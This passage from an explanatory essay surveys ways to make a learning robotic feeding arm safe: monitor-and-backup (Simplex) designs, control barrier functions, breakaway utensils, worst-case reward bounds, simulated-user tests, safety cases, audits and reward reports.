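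One version, the Simplex architecture, consists of a monitor and a backup controller. On the invented feeding arm, the learned policy would choose each movement, and the monitor would hand control to the backup just before the fork reached a state from which the backup could not stop it in time. The monitor must check the fork's speed as well as its distance from the lips. Suppose the fork must never come within 2 cm of the lips, and the arm can brake at 50 cm/s². At 6 cm from the lips, the fork has 4 cm to stop, so its speed must not exceed √(2 × 50 × 4) = 20 cm/s. At 3 cm, the limit is 10 cm/s.

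A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers choose a function *h* that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here *x* is the machine's state, *u* is the command, and ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with *h*; the simplest choice multiplies *h* by a constant. The safety margin may therefore shrink, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

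For the invented arm, let *h* be the distance from the lips minus 2 cm, and let α multiply it by 2 per second. At 6 cm from a motionless user, the fork may approach at up to 8 cm/s. At 3 cm the limit is 2 cm/s, and at 2 cm the fork must stop. If the learned policy commands 5 cm/s at 6 cm, the filter leaves the command unchanged, but it reduces a command of 12 cm/s to 8 cm/s because it picks the permitted command closest to the policy's. If the user's head has jerked forward and stopped 1 cm from the fork, the fork must back away at 2 cm/s or more. The learned weights do not appear in the condition, so misleading feedback cannot loosen it.

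Researchers have combined such limits with learning. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), Cosner, Tucker and colleagues used people's preferences to tune a controller with built-in barrier functions, and ran it on a four-legged robot. Hobbs and colleagues list exoskeletons and a motorised rehabilitation cycle among the published applications of safety filters.

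### Tests on feeding hardware

A limit can also be mechanical. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D-printed spoon holder that snaps when the spoon hits something with too much force. The target breaking force was 65 newtons, the most that ISO 15066, a specification for collaborative industrial robots, allows on a human face. The holder also had to survive 25 newtons so that it would not break while scooping food.

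The team dropped the holders onto a force sensor from increasing heights. At 4.2 cm, all three holders of the chosen design survived. At 4.4 cm, two broke, and the third survived with a reading of 65.0 newtons. The team took this single reading as the breaking force but acknowledge that the true value is slightly higher. The holder would work whatever the arm had learned, even if all the software failed. But it guards against sudden impacts rather than slow pressing, and the tests involved no users.

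*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) reports tests in which robots fed participants or prepared food under constraints on their behaviour, with an emergency stop if the measured force went too high. Each scenario had only five participants, aged 20 to 26, who rated how safe and appropriate the robot seemed. The researchers compared the full system with one that lacked the constraints, but for safety reasons they skipped this comparison when the robot handled sharp tools. Ratings from five young adults are weak evidence of whether the limits would protect someone who cannot turn away.

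*Kiri-Spoon* (2025) tested the Obi feeding robot at a residential home in Virginia with people who need help eating. The study compared a new kind of spoon with the standard one, so it tested a utensil and not a learned objective. There appears to be no published test of a feeding robot that learns its objective inside a verified safety filter.

### Where fixed limits fall short

A feeding arm has to let its user break the distance rule at every bite. Otherwise, when the user leans forward to take the food, the gap shrinks and the barrier condition makes the fork back away. Auto GCAS had a similar problem because landing means flying towards the ground, so its designers kept it from activating during landings. The arm would need a separate mode for bites, in which it held still and relied on a force limit, and it would have to recognise reliably when a bite was starting.

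The backup controller is also hard to choose. A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fork that freezes between someone's teeth is not clearly safe, and neither is one that pulls out quickly. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that software can check a backup's commands as it runs, so engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. This would permit a more sophisticated backup, but someone would still have to define what counts as safe while the fork is in the mouth.

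False alarms matter because they give users a reason to disable or loosen a safeguard. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off, and its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A user whose fork kept stopping short would have good reason to ask for wider limits. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the success of Simplex depends on a switching rule that is safe without reducing performance too much. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that a barrier-function filter can also create stable resting points that nobody intended. On a feeding arm, this could mean a fork that settles halfway to the mouth.

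The guarantees also hold only if the engineers' model of the machine is accurate, and only for things the machine can measure. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend Simplex for robots that use large AI models, but point out that software cannot monitor every property during operation, because some depend on hidden physical states or on the future. Whether someone has finished swallowing is a hidden state for a robot with a camera and a force sensor. A fixed pause between bites is a reasonable substitute, but somebody has to choose its length for each user, and the proof assumes that length is right. Similarly, a barrier function can show that the fork never comes within 2 cm of the lips, but not that 2 cm is safe for this user.

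Written safety rules are also hard to turn into conditions that software can check. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues wrote that this was not possible for existing standards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that AI models can draft the conditions if independent tools check them, but add that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to capture the intended meaning.

### Proving the worst case for a set of rewards

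The maker could instead restrict the weights so that every permitted objective leads to acceptable behaviour. Suppose a therapist has judged the slow approach safe for a particular user and the fast one unsafe. With the arm's usual feature scores, the slow approach leads by:

$$w \cdot [\Phi(\text{slow}) - \Phi(\text{fast})] = 0.5\,w_{\text{clearance}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{speed}}$$

This lead shrinks as the weight on speed rises and grows as the weight on clearance rises. If the software keeps the speed weight at or below 0.45 and the clearance weight at or above 0.55, the lead is smallest when both weights are at their limits, where it equals 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.005. Because this minimum is positive, the slow approach scores higher at every permitted pair of weights.

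A single line of arithmetic covers infinitely many objectives, whereas the draft plan for the FDA relied on testing a grid of them. It also scales far better as features are added, because finding the worst case for two given paths still takes one calculation, which sets each weight to whichever of its limits is less favorable to the safe path.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the idea to long sequences of actions. A policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so efficient algorithms can find the worst reward function in any set with flat sides, such as a box.

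*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses the same geometry to describe every set of weights under which a given behaviour is optimal. The slow approach is optimal whenever the weight on speed is at most five sixths of the weight on clearance. The box covers only part of that region. For example, it excludes a speed weight of 0.50 with a clearance weight of 0.65, although the slow approach still scores 0.025 higher there. A maker that checked the inequality directly instead of the box would reject fewer of its users' choices.

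Brown and colleagues more ambitiously set out to give a robot a short "driver's test" that shows whether it shares a person's values. Their exact proofs assume that the person can state their own reward function and that the robot uses the same features. The arm's maker needs less, because a therapist only has to say which approach is safe. Brown and colleagues also show, importantly for inspectors, that exact verification is impossible if a tester can only ask the robot what it would do, and can't see its weights or ask about its preferences.

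### The price of the proof

At lunch, the user of the hypothetical arm picks the fast approach. The usual update would make the arm switch to it, but the software clips the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, so the fork keeps coming slowly. The same would happen after a hundred identical answers. The arm is provably safe in the therapist's sense because the clipping keeps it from adopting the fast approach, which is the only choice the user made.

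This objection is serious, but how serious depends on how much the limits restrict what the user can change. With two features and two approaches, they leave the user nothing to change. If the arm had other features, such as the order of soup and bread, the user could teach those freely while the limits applied to speed and clearance. The arm should at least tell the user that it has refused, so that they can ask the therapist to reconsider.

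The proof is also fragile. If the slow approach's clearance score were 0.79 instead of 0.80, the fast approach would win at the worst corner, so a measurement error of 0.01 is enough to void the proof. A wider margin would prevent this but reject more choices. The proof also covers only the two paths it compares. The better planner's third path beats the slow approach throughout the permitted range (if the draft plan's outer limits of 0.30 and 0.70 also apply). If that planner were installed, the proof would still be correct, but the arm would stop using the slow approach. A real arm can follow countless paths, so the maker would probably also need a safety filter to remove the dangerous ones before the reward function ranks the rest.

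The arm could also keep the full range of weights and choose whichever behaviour has the best worst-case score, but that behaviour can be random. In one example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the worst-case return is proportional to the smaller of *x* and 1 − *x*, where *x* is the probability of taking the first of two actions, so the best policy is to toss a coin. A feeding arm that did this might bring the fork from the left or the right at random, which would be unpleasant for someone trying to anticipate it.

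### Testing the way the arm learns

For users to have a real choice between the slow and fast approaches, the weights must be able to cross the line between them. The maker must then show that the weights seldom cross it by mistake. It can do this with simulated users because it sets their true preferences.

Suppose a simulated user wants the slow approach, but a tremor makes them press the wrong picture one time in five. Under the draft plan's limit of 0.02 per meal, three wrong answers in a row switch a new arm to the fast approach. The chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so about 80 of 10,000 such users would have the fast approach by the end of the first day, unless they noticed and rejected the change. The maker could reduce that number to about three by lowering the limit so that a switch takes five wrong answers in a row.

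These figures depend heavily on the guess about how often tremor makes people press the wrong picture. If it happens two times in five, the original 80 becomes 640. A worse problem is that simulated users are easiest to program with the choice model the arm already assumes, and such a test mostly checks the software against its own assumptions. A useful test would include people who don't fit the model, such as users who are still discovering what they like, users who answer less accurately as they tire, and caregivers who push the arm because of something it doesn't measure.

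Random tests can also miss rare situations, so some researchers search for them deliberately. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the software treats a designer's current weights as evidence about the right ones rather than as final. It then proposes the situation in which revised weights would give the most information about the right ones. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and corrects the weights, and the process repeats.

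They tried this on a simulated car merging into another lane, with a reward function of six features. With simulated designers, the method found good weights faster than choosing situations at random or picking the most crowded roads (p < .05). Some of the most useful situations looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. The researchers also had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over four rounds. The experts' cars broke fewer rules, on average, when the software chose the situations.

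A similar search for the feeding arm could vary the chair angle, head position and type of food until the learned weights produced a bad approach. But He and Dragan acknowledge that their method is not formally guaranteed to find such cases. It also needs realistic situations to search, and it will not find a failure involving a breathing tube if the simulator doesn't include one.

### Building a safety argument

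A certifier needs to know how all these tests fit together. Engineers in safety-critical industries often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provides templates for making this argument about machine learning and a process for gathering the evidence.

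*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for software that learns by trial and error from a reward. The process has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements, planning the data and tests, training, verification and deployment. A separate team plans the verification, and the developers do not see the plan while they build the system.

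The demonstration used a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
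| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so the team concluded that it should return to an earlier stage. This is good evidence for having independent testers look for failures. The 57.6% is within sampling error of 60%, but the increase in time spent in unsafe zones is harder to dismiss.

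The example also shows that a neat safety argument can contain a weak step. The requirement was that the vehicle never spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test result was an average. Many missions could have gone well over the limit even though the average was 15.94. A safety argument for a feeding arm would have the same flaw if it relied on an average pause of ten seconds between bites, since the user might choke on a bite that came after only four seconds.

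Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the work on a physical robot. Their vehicle also had a reward function written by its engineers, so the maker of the hypothetical arm would have to adapt the method again. The maker would test the update rule, and might require that fewer than 1 in 1,000 users who want the slow approach ever get the fast one. Even if the result were convincing, a particular user could not learn from it whether they were one of the exceptions.

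### Audits and reward reports

Inspectors could also examine what an arm has learned. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) proposes an audit in which a group of people watch short segments of a robot's behaviour and mark each one as acceptable, or as either unsafe or contrary to what people want. The robot would then be sold with a specification sheet giving the share of acceptable segments for each task, so that buyers know which tasks to avoid using it for. During training, the auditors could also replace the reward function if they disliked the behaviour.

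Unlike every method discussed so far, human auditors can notice a fork passing close to someone's eyes even if the software has no feature for it. But a single score treats a late bite and a near-choking as equally bad. The sheet would describe the arm only as it was on the day of the audit, and the arm could learn something new at the next meal. Bharadhwaj says the scheme is not practical as it stands, partly because people can't supervise a robot for days while it trains.

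*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that changes along with the system. The document records what the system optimises, why its designers chose that, and what they have learned since. The entries below for the feeding arm are invented.

| Section | Example for the invented arm |
|---|---|
| System details | The maker, a contact address and the version of the learning rule |
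| Optimisation intent | Fit the approach to the user's choices. Known failure: pushes meant to protect the eyes can speed up the fork |
| Institutional interface | The arm takes over part of the caregiver's judgement about pace. The user can contest a change by rejecting it |
| Implementation | Two features, with a step size of 0.2 and limits on both weights |
| Evaluation | Results from simulated users and a month-long trial, with reasons why real meals may differ |
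| System maintenance | Review every three months, or sooner if coughing increases by a fifth. A changelog explains each revision |

The second section should also list "oversight metrics", measurements that matter but are not part of the reward. For the arm, these might be coughing and leftovers. Writing them down before sale would make it harder for the maker to dismiss them later. A report can also name a group with the power to demand an audit, which could include users' organisations.

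*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) sets certification as the long-term goal and suggests adding reward reports to existing conformity assessments as a first step. There is little evidence so far that the reports prevent harm. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, which show only that people can write such reports. None of the examples involves a machine that touches people.

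A report on the learning rule also needs a separate, automatic record for each arm. This record has to include the versions of the features and the planner as well as the weights, because if an update has changed how the arm measures clearance, restoring the old weights may not restore the old behaviour.

Records can shorten the time a bad objective stays in use if somebody reads them. They cannot stop a feeding robot's fork, so they work better as a supplement to fixed limits than as a replacement.

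### Harms that break no rule

Ames and colleagues recall an old distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things do not happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. A feeding arm whose fork never leaves the plate satisfies the barrier condition without feeding the user. The proof about the worst reward has a similar limit, since it guarantees a slow approach even for a user who tires before the meal is over. Tests and reports can cover how well the arm feeds people, but only if someone sets a demanding target. For example, an arm that matched the delivery vehicle's 60% would miss two bites in every five.

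Harms that nobody has thought to measure are harder to deal with. Once the maker knows about the risk to the user's eyes, it can write a barrier function for them, because the camera already tracks the face. But it can't write one for a danger it hasn't imagined, and its simulated users will only have the preferences its programmers gave them. Auditors may spot such a danger, but only if it arises during a meal they watch.

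All four approaches could miss the arm's influence on its user. Gilbert and colleagues call it "exogenous feedback" when the setting shifts in response to the system, and consider it unavoidable in practice. If the arm got its user accustomed to smaller meals, as in the earlier example, every bite would still stay within the distance and force limits, and the weights would stay in their permitted range. The tests could not have revealed the problem because the simulated users had fixed tastes. An auditor watching the user eat lunch would see someone who seemed content. If the reward report listed body weight as an oversight metric, someone might notice the decline, but they would still have to find out whether the illness, the food or the arm had caused it.
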